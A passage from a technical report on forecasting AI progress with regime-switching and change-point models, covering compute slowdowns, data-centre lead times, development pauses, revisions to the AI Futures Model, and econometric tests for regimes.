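A forecaster who finds the comparison only partly convincing can give the old record half weight, counting one winter in 116 normal quarters. The first forecaster's average entry probability is then 0.93%, almost the same as before, because the prior was already close to the rate in the record. The 95% range widens to between 0.11% and 2.6%. The second forecaster's average rises from 2.1% to 2.8%, closer to the prior of 5%. Discounting the winters therefore gives the prior more influence, and makes a low rate more credible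 only for a forecaster whose prior already favored one.

The winters also give no basis for estimating the risk of disruption from war, a pandemic or a depression, since no war has yet cut off the supply of AI chips and neither winter came from a pandemic or a depression. A forecaster has to add these hazards separately. Adding the 0.64% a quarter from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raises the first forecaster's total from 0.90% to about 1.5% a quarter, which implies a 27% chance that some disruption begins within five years. The sum is rough because it combines a record of funding with a judgement about a goal for 2043, but it is a more complete starting point than either figure alone. A forecaster could test the result with entry probabilities from 0.2% to 4% a quarter, which covers the ranges from both priors.

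## What simulations of slower AI development show

A war, an export ban or a market crash would affect AI capability indirectly, through chips, money or research staff. Causal models calculate capability from these inputs, so they can show how much a disruption would affect capability and after what delay. They can also show whether a forecaster should model regime switches in capability itself or in its inputs.

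### From compute growth to time horizon

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker start *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* with two equations. In the first, time horizon Y depends on effective training compute,

Y = F(AC),

where C is training compute and A is an algorithmic multiplier, so doubling A is worth as much as doubling the compute. In the second, algorithms improve at the rate

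dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger λ makes extra experiments more productive, and a larger β makes new ideas harder to find as old ones accumulate.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β. Algorithmic growth slows when A^β rises faster than E^λ and speeds up when A^β rises more slowly, so it settles where the two rise equally fast. There, g(A) = (λ/β)g(E), where g is a growth rate. The paper estimates that half of any gap between the actual rate and this settled rate closes within months.

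Time horizon grows at γ[g(C) + g(A)], where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of total research compute R, both grow at the rate g(R), so

g(Y) = γ(1 + λ/β)g(R).

The last step relies on the period from 2019 to 2025, when time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this equation, that requires γ to be constant too. The ratio of the two growth rates then also holds in the future, so halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

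The paper checks whether γ is constant by comparing models within the same family (Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5), which share algorithms but differ in training compute. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explains 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of time horizon. The relationship flattens among the largest models, though less so after correcting for how efficiently each used its compute. These results mildly support a constant γ, since they come from only two families and many of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks.

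A more serious problem is that growth in time horizon sped up in 2024. Unless growth in research compute sped up by the same factor, either γ changed or something other than compute contributed. The model also leaves out research labour, so it rules out by assumption a future in which AI researchers keep progress going without more chips.

#### The projected delays

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker project future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030 and assume that growth then continues at the 2029–30 rate. Projected compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. As a result, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% time horizon of one month seven years later than it otherwise would.

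Harder milestones slip further because more of the path to them lies in the slow period. Suppose growth falls at date S to a fraction r of its old rate. A milestone that the old trend would have reached at date T is then late by

(T − S)(1/r − 1).

If r is one quarter, a milestone due one year after the slowdown begins arrives three years late, and one due two years after it arrives six years late.

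This projection assumes that compute growth slows permanently at a known date. The resulting delay can depend as much on the pace of progress beforehand as on the slowdown itself, and recent progress has already overtaken part of the projection. Starting from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, METR's trend since 2023 reaches one month, or about 167 working hours, in mid-2027. That is before the projected slowdown starts, so the 50% milestone would not be delayed.

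### Lead times

OpenAI's projected slowdown also has a plausible physical cause. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning a new model and deploying it.

| What the company needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
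| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps because they are unsure of the returns, checking the results of each step before paying for the next. Growth slows if the steps take longer. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, has been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The same growth would then take ten years instead of five, and by the formula above, time horizon would grow half as fast. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a central estimate of a year in most places but eight months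 in one, and considers four months plausible.

A switching model with a constant average growth rate in each regime would miss this kind of slowdown, because growth falls as the stock gets larger without any change of regime. The forecaster could instead let average compute growth in the normal regime decline as the stock grows, and keep the disrupted regime for sudden shocks.

Lead times also help set the length of those shocks. If a disruption lasts until the industry has replaced what it lost, a shortage of delivered chips lasts about two quarters, the loss of a data centre about six, and the loss of a leading-edge factory about 18. The corresponding quarterly staying probabilities are 0.50, 0.83 and 0.94. These probabilities are rough because construction follows a schedule, which urgency can shorten. For example, the AI company xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while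 such projects typically take one to two years.

When growth in a company's total compute slows, the company can keep its training compute growing quickly for a while by moving chips from other work to training. Epoch AI thinks training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years this way. If total compute grows 2.2-fold a year and training compute fivefold, the share used for training rises 2.3-fold a year. A company that starts with one fifth of its compute in training would be using all of it for training after two years. The shift would leave fewer chips for experiments, so algorithmic progress would slow before growth in training compute did.

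### Why a six-week delay costs two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulated the effect of Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run. In the simulation, the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

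The only buffer Lifland names is that research and development continue, but its effect can be large. If the chips reserved for pretraining are used for experiments instead, and the postponed run then benefits from six weeks of algorithmic improvements, Anthropic recovers much of the lost time when training resumes. It can also keep improving its existing models. The simulated loss of two to three days is about 6% of the six weeks, or 0.02 doublings, compared with 0.35 for a complete halt.

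In the same model, a shorter delay that recurs has much larger effects. Amodei has proposed a waiting period between developing a model and using it for AI research. The simulation measures the delay to two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), at which point a company would be willing to replace all its human researchers with AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate nearly all white-collar work.

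| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period slows the feedback from AI to AI research with each new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once and leaves most research running. A forecaster who enters every announced pause as a quarter in the disrupted regime would therefore overstate how much pauses slow progress. But the 6% ratio should not be applied to a two-year pause, because gains from further work on old models would presumably shrink, and some algorithms can only be shown to work in a large new training run.

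### A forecast that was too slow

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the automation of coding and AI research and the resulting speed-up in progress. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new ways to calibrate the model, mainly based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The spread of the model's forecasts faced an unplanned test that November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the August forecast, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

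An event with a 4% probability happens one time in 25, so a single miss cannot prove that the spread was too narrow, but it should lower a forecaster's confidence in the model. Suppose the forecaster initially gave a 10% chance that the model lacked a fast regime, and thought such a regime would produce a 1.7-fold speed-up with a probability of 40%. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should raise the chance that the model lacks this regime to 0.1 × 0.4/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04), or 53%.

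The size of the miss is uncertain. If the overall pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, which agrees with the group's figure. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3, and the same split would then put AI's contribution at only 1.23. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits Anthropic's scores with a jump at the Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which also leaves less of a speedup to attribute to AI.

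#### A missing fast regime

In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist offers an explanation close to a switching model. OpenAI's capability trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. Because each company sped up only once, the frontier as a whole did not speed up fourfold. Anthropic may have reached the fast regime of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

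On this reading, the model erred more by leaving out a change of method that had already happened once elsewhere than by how it treated AI research done by AI. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant after the switch, whereas it should keep rising if AI progress is feeding back into AI research. A year of data since the break, much of it from one company's unreleased models, is too little to distinguish the two.

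#### Wrong parameters

There is more direct evidence that a parameter was wrong. The December 2025 version of the model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups in AI research before that milestone. The estimate of those speed-ups in METR's later report was much higher.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, narrows down the error by dividing the feedback into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He concludes that he had greatly underestimated the first stage. He changes his view of the second only a little, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. The third also seems somewhat stronger to him, because some of the recent acceleration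 came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning.

#### A missing feedback

The model also assumes that compute growth does not respond to progress. ronbodkin (2026), who built a variant of the model, says in *AI Takeoff* that both versions use a fixed projection of compute. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more chips. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, which leaves compute for experiments as a likely cause.

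Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double progress through labour alone, a company needs 2^(1/0.55), or 3.5 times, as much labour. If it also doubles its compute, it needs only twice the labour. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this increase in compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below 50%. At exactly half, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.41 instead of 1.7, and the model's error would be smaller. The model would still have missed the response of compute to progress. That response also matters for disruptions, because it could make a stall worse if disappointing progress led companies to buy fewer chips.

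#### The group's own response

Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the model's parameters and its structure, in an analysis they call highly preliminary. Their first leading candidate concerns AI coding that falls just short of the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This candidate fits the evidence from the December 2025 revision, but they reached no firm conclusion.

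The new forecast keeps the model and its parameter distributions but uses only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median arrival date of SAR in these histories is February 2027. The median is later if the histories must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because growth between the two dates is slower in these histories than in most that match only the November figure.

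Keeping only the runs that match the present can correct a parameter, but it cannot add a mechanism that every simulation lacks. If fewer than 4% of 10,000 runs pass, fewer than 400 remain, all with unusual parameters. If Anthropic actually sped up because it adopted a method late, these runs match the present for the wrong reason and will overstate future acceleration. A model with a hidden fast regime would attribute part of the speed-up to that regime, which could later end.

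The group had also erred in the other direction, by predicting progress that was too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. That scenario was a single path with no stated uncertainty range, so the two errors are not strictly comparable. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Errors and revisions this large are a reason to widen the forecast as well as to move its centre.

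The new forecast still leaves out disruptions. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and ronbodkin considers a fixed compute projection reasonable for about two years "absent a market crash". In ronbodkin's own variant, the date of TED-AI also depends heavily on how fast AI's judgement about hard-to-measure research value improves. The variant puts TED-AI in February 2029 if that judgement improves slowly and in June 2027 if it improves as fast as the AI Futures Model assumes for research judgement in general, a difference of 20 months, which is as long as a substantial disruption.

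### Downturns that begin with the boom

A market crash would be an outside shock in these simulations. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, the market model mentioned in the opening section, high rates of diffusion or investment cause booms and busts without an outside shock. The boom creates the conditions for the downturn, so the chance of leaving the normal regime depends on how far the boom has progressed.

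The logistic map, the standard textbook example of chaos, shows how this can happen. Let x be investment as a share of the most the market could absorb, and let next year's value be

x(t+1) = r × x(t) × [1 − x(t)].

The factor x(t) makes investment build on itself, and the last factor reduces it as the market fills up. The parameter r sets the strength of the response. At r = 2.8, investment settles at 64% of the maximum. At r = 3.2 it alternates between 51% and 80%, and at r = 3.9 it never settles or repeats. Starting from 50%, it goes to 98%, 10%, 34%, 87%, 44%, 96% and 14%.

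A Markov chain fitted to such a series would give every boom year the same chance of a crash, even though a year at 96% always leads to one and a year at 50% always leads to a further rise. The level of investment alone is enough reason to raise the probability, without any new observation of a war or a crash.

This is a strong objection to using constant transition probabilities to forecast the next year or two, but a weaker one for longer forecasts. Small differences in the starting value grow quickly in a chaotic system, so a forecaster with imperfect data soon cannot predict which years will bring crashes, and random switches become a fair approximation. Real investment also responds to profits, interest rates and politics, which the map does not include.

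The logistic curve for changing transition probabilities can represent part of the effect. The outside variable z could be the number of doublings by which the ratio of AI investment to AI revenue exceeds its usual level. In an invented example, if the chance of entering a disruption is 1% a quarter when z is zero and 4% when z is one, the curve gives 15% when z is two. The simulation must update z as investment and revenue change, so that a long boom raises the risk and a crash lowers it again. The AI record contains no completed bust that could be used to estimate the curve's slope, so the forecaster would have to choose the slope and test several values.

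### A hidden regime on compute

A forecaster can combine these pieces by letting a Markov chain govern compute growth and letting the equations of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker turn compute into capability. In each quarter, the program would

1. draw the compute regime, with an entry probability that may depend on investment;
2. draw the growth of installed compute for that regime;
3. divide the compute between training and experiments;
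4. update the algorithms, then calculate capability after a delay for training and release.

A worked example shows the effect of the third and fourth steps. ronbodkin's projection of about 180% growth a year equals about 1.5 doublings a year. Suppose compute and algorithms each normally add 1.5 doublings a year to capability, for the usual total of three. The example sets λ, β and γ to one, keeps the division of compute constant and ignores the release delay. Compute stops growing for two years, then resumes its old growth rate.

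| Year | Compute growth (doublings) | Algorithm growth | Capability growth | Capability behind old trend at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.0 |

Existing chips continue to run experiments during the halt in compute growth, so algorithms still improve, but the same number of experiments adds a shrinking fraction to what researchers already know. After compute growth resumes, algorithmic progress takes years to regain its old rate, so a two-year halt becomes a milder slowdown lasting four or five years. In this model, algorithmic work delays part of the loss, but the final loss is still six doublings, the same as if capability had stopped completely for two years.

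The loss can be smaller if research labour also contributes to algorithmic progress. An appendix to the paper adds labour to the equation for algorithms. With Greenblatt's weights, and labour that keeps growing at its normal rate throughout the halt, the eventual loss in algorithms is only 45% as large as it is without labour, and the total loss falls to about 4.4 doublings. Assuming normal labour growth is optimistic for AI researchers, since they run on the same chips.

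Capability can fully catch up only if compute does too. If all the delayed chips arrived at the end of the second year and went into use immediately, capability would gain seven doublings in the third year and end it only 0.4 doublings behind its old trend. Algorithms that work best at large scale could have a similar effect. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with made-up numbers, of an algorithm that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. If researchers found such algorithms during a shortage, they could supply the stock of unused ideas that catch-up needs.

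Stockpiles of chips, by contrast, shorten a disruption before it affects capability. In the earlier example, a disruption has a 9% chance of ending each quarter. Reserves that cover two quarters of normal expansion would absorb the 17% of disruptions that end within that time and take two quarters off the rest, reducing the average loss of compute by 17%. A partial fall in deliveries slows the growth of installed compute but doesn't stop it, because the chips already installed keep working. If installed compute normally grows by 1.5 doublings a year and deliveries fall to half their planned level, it still grows by 0.9 doublings a year.

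Placing the regime on compute also makes the data easier to interpret. In the third year of the example, capability grows by about 0.54 doublings a quarter, which is closer to the normal regime's 0.75 than to the disrupted regime's 0.15. A filter using only capability data would therefore tend to show the disruption as over while the shortfall was still growing. Compute figures would show when the halt began and ended, and the equations would predict the slow return. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. If every leading company regularly published such figures, forecasters could see chips moving from experiments to training, which can keep capability growing for a year or two after total compute has slowed.

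The drawback of this model is that it has more uncertain parameters. A two-regime model of capability has five, and this one adds λ, β, γ, the weight of labour, the release delay and the size of any reserves. The link from compute to capability may also change, as the acceleration of 2024 suggests. A regime on capability is still the better choice for a stall that begins when a training method stops producing gains, because compute could keep growing normally throughout.

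## How switching models compare with jumps and breaks in tests

A switching model needs more parameters than a trend with one-off jumps or breaks, so the extra parameters are justified only if it describes or forecasts the same data better. Economists have tested whether series such as output contain more than one regime, and the evidence is often weak. They have also compared the models' forecasts, and found that switching models seldom improve the central forecast but describe the range of outcomes better.

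### Testing whether regimes exist

Statisticians usually compare a simple model with a larger one using a likelihood-ratio test, whose statistic is twice the rise in log-likelihood. If the simple model is true and the larger one adds a single parameter, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

This rule assumes that every parameter has a true value, which the estimates approach as data accumulate. If growth has only one regime, the staying probabilities have no true value, because a switch between two identical regimes changes nothing. As Hamilton explains, the estimates then do not converge. Fitting the model selects whichever pattern of switching best matches the noise, much as a search over many break dates finds one that fits well by chance, so the usual threshold is too low.

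A second problem is that the likelihood hardly changes at first if the two regime means move slightly apart while average growth stays the same. The gap affects only the variance and clustering of growth, which depend on its square. Boldin notes that this flatness invalidates the standard tests even after correcting for the missing transition probabilities.

Hansen (1992), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test under Nonstandard Conditions*, treated the likelihood as a function of the unknown parameters and derived a bound on how large a standardised likelihood ratio statistic can become by chance. On American output, the test could not reject a single-regime model with four lags in favour of Hamilton's 1989 model, though Hansen found strong evidence for a different model. Because a test based on a bound rejects too rarely, the failure to reject does not show that recessions are only strings of bad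 shocks, and more than thirty years of quarterly data left the question open.

Hansen presents the theory as covering both problems, but Boldin says it corrects only the first. *Asymptotic Null Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test in Markov Switching Models* derives the statistic's distribution, rather than a bound, for two-regime models under certain assumptions.

#### A test for clustered errors

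Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger (2014) test for regime switching without estimating the switching model. Hamilton's survey describes their test, which has four steps when the mean switches.

1. Fit the single-regime model and express each quarter's error in standard deviations, u(t).
2. Choose a trial persistence ρ and calculate g(t) = u(t)² − 1 + 2Σρᵏu(t)u(t−k), summing over all earlier quarters.
3. Use a regression to remove the part of g(t) that a different constant mean or variance would explain. Then compare the total of g(t) with the variation that remains, counting a negative total as zero.
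4. Repeat for other values of ρ, keep the largest result, and compare it with the results from artificial series that have no regimes.

The sum in the second step detects clustering. With ρ = 0.8, two errors of −1.5 in successive quarters add 2 × 0.8 × 2.25, or 3.6. Five quarters apart, they add only 1.5. Errors of opposite sign lower the total. Ordinary carry-over from one quarter to the next also produces clusters, so the single-regime model should include lag terms. Hamilton suggests trying values of ρ from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, but a forecaster looking for AI disruptions as persistent as those in the worked examples would have to include 0.9.

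The test needs a lot of data. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (2023) notes that the smallest gap it can detect shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size. Halving that gap therefore takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for the smallest detectable effect in most tests.

Hamilton's 1989 sample had 131 quarters and a gap between regimes of about two standard deviations of the noise. By the fourth-root rule, a series of 28 quarters would need a gap 1.5 times as large, or about three standard deviations, to give equally strong evidence. The gap in the worked AI examples is only two standard deviations, and disruptions in those examples are much rarer than recessions.

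#### A penalty for rare regimes

Instead of testing, a forecaster can choose the number of regimes that gives the best fit after a penalty for complexity. Smith, Naik and Tsai (2006) designed such a criterion for switching models, which Hamilton also describes. It adds to −2 times the log-likelihood a penalty of

Σ T(i)[T(i) + Nk] / [T(i) − Nk − 2].

N is the number of regimes, T(i) is the expected number of quarters in regime i, and k is the number of regression coefficients (one if growth depends only on the regime mean). The table shows how much a second regime must raise the log-likelihood for the two-regime model to score better on the criterion.

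| Length of series | Quarters in the rarer regime | Required rise in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 131 quarters | 37 | 4.5 |
| 28 quarters | 14 | 6.2 |
| 28 quarters | 5 | 16.4 |
| 28 quarters | 4 or fewer | The formula breaks down |

The first row uses the length of Hamilton's sample and the share of recession quarters that his estimates imply. The last row applies to AI disruptions. If a tenth of quarters are disrupted, a 28-quarter series contains about three disrupted quarters on average, so the criterion cannot be used.

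### Regimes that never return

A Markov-switching model assumes that growth returns to rates it has had before. Siddhartha Chib's change-point model (1998) drops this assumption. The series starts in regime 1, and in each period it either stays in its present regime or moves to the next one, so it never returns to an earlier regime. Each new regime has its own growth rate, which the model can draw at random, for example from a distribution centred on the previous rate.

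A break model can be written as a switching model in which most transition probabilities are zero, so the usual filter still works. Forecasting is difficult, though, because a model fitted with three past breaks stays in its fourth regime forever.

*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004; final version 2006) uses a model that can produce new breaks. It assumes that the growth rates and noise levels of all regimes come from a common distribution, and that the probabilities of staying in each regime come from another. Both distributions are estimated from the past regimes. For each possible future, the program simulates, period by period, whether the current regime ends. If it does, the program draws the next regime's parameters from the common distributions before continuing. The final forecast also averages over the possible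 numbers of past breaks, weighting each by its probability given the data.

If past regimes were similar to each other, the model predicts that the next one will resemble them. If they differed a lot, the forecast becomes much wider after a break.

Guidolin (2012), in *Markov Switching Models in Empirical Finance*, considers change-point models a good way to represent regime shifts caused by technological change. The AI record supports this view. Time horizon grew by about 0.43 doublings a quarter until 2024 and has grown by about 0.75 since, and no AI series has yet returned to an earlier pace. A two-regime model fitted to that history can forecast only those two rates. If the next training method raised growth to 1.4 doublings a quarter, the model could fit it only as an extreme case of the fast regime. Pesaran and colleagues warn that wrongly assuming that regimes recur makes the parameter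 estimates inconsistent, so more data will not correct them. If regimes do recur, however, the assumption leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

#### What two growth rates reveal about a third

The change-point model still relies on past breaks, and AI has had few. With one break in about 31 quarters, the chance of another is about 3.2% a quarter, or 48% over five years. If the acceleration of late 2025 counts as a second break, these figures rise to 6.5% and 74%.

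The size of the next break is much less certain. Suppose growth rates come from a normal distribution, and the forecaster has to estimate its mean and spread from the two known rates. Those rates have an average of 0.59 doublings a quarter and a standard deviation of 0.23. A 95% range for the third rate extends 15.6 standard deviations either side of the average, from about −2.9 to 4.1 doublings a quarter. With seven past regimes, it would extend only 2.6 standard deviations either side. An AI forecaster therefore has to supply most of the distribution as a prior, perhaps by considering how fast research could go with much more or much less compute.

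Guidolin points out that a single model can also include both recurring and new regimes. For AI, the normal growth rate could take a new value at each break and never return to an old one, while a Markov chain moves progress in and out of disruptions. A new training method would then change the normal growth rate but not the chance that a blockade begins or ends.

### Contests over the central forecast

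*A comparison of the forecast performance of Markov-switching and threshold autoregressive models* (Clements and Krolzig, 1998) tests how well the two kinds of model forecast postwar American output. In a threshold model, the regime depends on whether recent growth is above or below a fixed level, so the regime is not hidden.

Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, reports little uniformity in the rankings of the switching, threshold and linear models in that contest, which the 1998 paper attributed to the structural instability of two-regime models. He then ran a similar contest with Hamilton's exact model, estimating it on data up to 1984 and forecasting 1985 to mid-1996, one to eight quarters ahead. This gave 46 forecasts at the shortest horizon and 39 at the longest. The linear model was the best overall by root mean squared error, which penalises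 large misses most heavily, but its lead was small.

Siliverstovs and van Dijk (2003), in *Forecasting Industrial Production with Linear, Nonlinear, and Structural Change Models*, ran a larger test on monthly industrial production in the G7 countries. They compared a linear model, a model with breaks, a threshold model and two switching models. Starting with data from 1960 to 1975, they forecast one to twelve months ahead, then added a month of data, re-estimated every model and forecast again, until the end of 2000. The linear model had the lowest mean squared error on average, but most models came close to it. The break model did well for Britain and Italy and very badly for Canada and the United States.

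#### Why regimes add so little on average

Krolzig derives a formula that helps to explain these results. With two regimes and one lag term, the forecast h periods ahead is

μ + αʰ[y(t) − μ] + (m₁ − m₂)(fʰ − αʰ)[P − P̄].

Here μ is long-run average growth, α is the lag coefficient, f is the persistence of the regimes, P is the filtered probability of regime 1 and P̄ is its long-run share. The first two terms form an ordinary linear forecast, and the last corrects for the current regime. If the regimes are as persistent as ordinary shocks (f = α), the correction is zero and the linear forecast is the best possible.

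Otherwise, the correction is largest in the rarer regime. In the worked AI example, with no lag term, the gap between means is 0.6 doublings, persistence is 0.9 and nine tenths of quarters are normal. If the current quarter is known to be normal, the correction for the next quarter is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.05 doublings. If the current quarter is known to be disrupted, it is about −0.49 doublings, nine times as large. A contest that averages over mostly normal quarters will therefore show little benefit from the model.

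Krolzig tested this directly by starting forecasts during and just after the 1990–91 recession. A switching model with a third, high-growth regime and different noise in each regime beat the linear model by a large margin. This supports the formula, but the result comes from a single recession, and Krolzig turned to the three-regime model after the two-regime version did badly. In a related model of output and employment, the high-growth regime stopped appearing after 1985, so even the American business cycle may have changed in a way that a fixed set of recurring regimes would miss.

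#### Breaks in interest rates

Change-point models have had more success with the central forecast. Pesaran and colleagues estimated one on monthly American Treasury bill rates from 1947 to 1997, and a version with six breaks fitted best. From December 1997, they forecast each of the next 60 months. The root mean squared error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model without breaks that used the full sample and 2.00 for one that used only the last five years of data.

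These results are less decisive than 60 forecasts might suggest, because all the forecasts start from the same month and the sharp fall in interest rates after 2000 accounts for much of the difference. The comparison also included no model with recurring regimes. It is good evidence for allowing future breaks in a five-year forecast, but it does not show whether new or recurring regimes describe interest rates better.

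### The range of outcomes

Two forecasts can have the same mean and standard deviation but imply very different risks. In the worked example, with persistence of 0.9, the switching model gives expected growth of 13.8 doublings over five years, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The table compares this forecast with a bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation.

| Outcome after five years | Switching model | Bell curve |
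|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 doublings | 4% | 0.5% |
| More than 18 doublings | 1% | 8% |

The bell curve understates the probability of a very slow five years by a factor of eight and overstates the probability of a very fast five years by about the same factor. The two models would tie in a contest that scored only their central forecasts.

Siliverstovs and van Dijk also tested the forecast ranges and full distributions. A good 90% range should contain 90% of the outcomes, and the misses should not come in clusters. The two switching models did best on almost all of these tests, for 50%, 75% and 90% ranges. The linear model, which had done best on the central forecast, ranked last or next to last.

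For forecasts of full distributions, one test favoured the break model and another favoured the switching models. Siliverstovs and van Dijk trusted the second test because, for Germany, Japan and the United States, many actual outcomes fell completely outside the break model's simulated range, while this happened only once with the switching models. The break model used only the data since the last break and assumed that no more breaks would come, so its ranges were sometimes far too narrow. The Treasury bill comparison showed the same weakness. In 2001 and 2002, about two thirds of outcomes fell in the outer tails of the forecast that assumed no new breaks, although those tails should contain only a tenth of outcomes. No outcomes fell in the outer tails of the forecast that allowed for new breaks.

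#### How far the result carries over to AI

Both switching models in the G7 comparison let the size of random variation differ between regimes, and the linear model did not. Some of their advantage may therefore come from identifying volatile periods rather than slow ones. A forecaster who uses the same σ for every AI regime, which is safer with so little data, would lose that part of the advantage.

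The forecast horizons were also short. Forecasting industrial production up to a year ahead tests whether a model identifies the current regime and assigns the right spread to the next few months, but a five-year AI forecast depends more on how often regimes begin and how long they last.

None of these tests includes the 2020 pandemic, when output collapsed and rebounded within months. Siliverstovs and van Dijk also smoothed out any month whose growth was more than three standard deviations from the average, so their test would have removed such a shock from the data. The good results for switching models concern ordinary recessions and provide no evidence about how the models would handle a sudden halt in chip supply.

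Guidolin observes that a model can misjudge the timing of regimes and still forecast the whole distribution well. This matters for AI because a forecast can reasonably estimate the chance that a blockade begins within five years, even though nobody can say in which quarter it might begin.

### Short samples

Even when a switching model is correct, the forecaster has to estimate it. Krolzig measured the resulting loss of accuracy by generating 1,000 artificial series from Hamilton's model and forecasting each one with several rival models. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast errors, in percentage points of growth.

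| Forecasting model | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model with known parameters | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Switching model, estimated | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Linear model, estimated | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Threshold model, estimated | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

In a simulation with known parameters, the switching model's forecast errors one quarter ahead are about 5% smaller than the linear model's. Estimating the parameters reduces this advantage to about 2%, and it disappears three years ahead. The simulation assumes that the switching model is right and that there is no structural change, so a real series should be harder to forecast. Krolzig's results on actual output were worse, and he suspects that a structural break after the estimation period was responsible.

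Part of the error in switching forecasts arises because, when the regime is known, the standard method uses only past observations from that regime, as Boot and Pick (2016) point out in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*. They also give some weight to observations from the other regimes, which adds bias but reduces random error, and choose the weights that minimise the expected squared error. In their application, the resulting forecasts were more precise than linear ones.

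Pooling disrupted quarters with normal ones helps most when stalls are mild. Suppose a forecaster has 3 disrupted quarters and 25 normal ones, with the same noise as in the worked example, and wants to estimate average growth in disruptions. If the true gap between the regimes is 0.6 doublings a quarter, the best estimate gives the normal quarters a weight of 8%, which lowers the mean squared error by 8% compared with using the disrupted quarters alone. If the gap is only 0.15, the weight and the reduction in error are both 53%. In practice, the forecaster would have to estimate the gap too.

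#### How much data would be enough

Samples of AI progress are small even by these standards. METR's data up to November 2025 contain 15 record-setting models over about 28 quarters, and the search for a break in research skill used 17. The number of disruptions matters more than the number of models, because ten models released during one stall still provide only one observation of how long a stall lasts.

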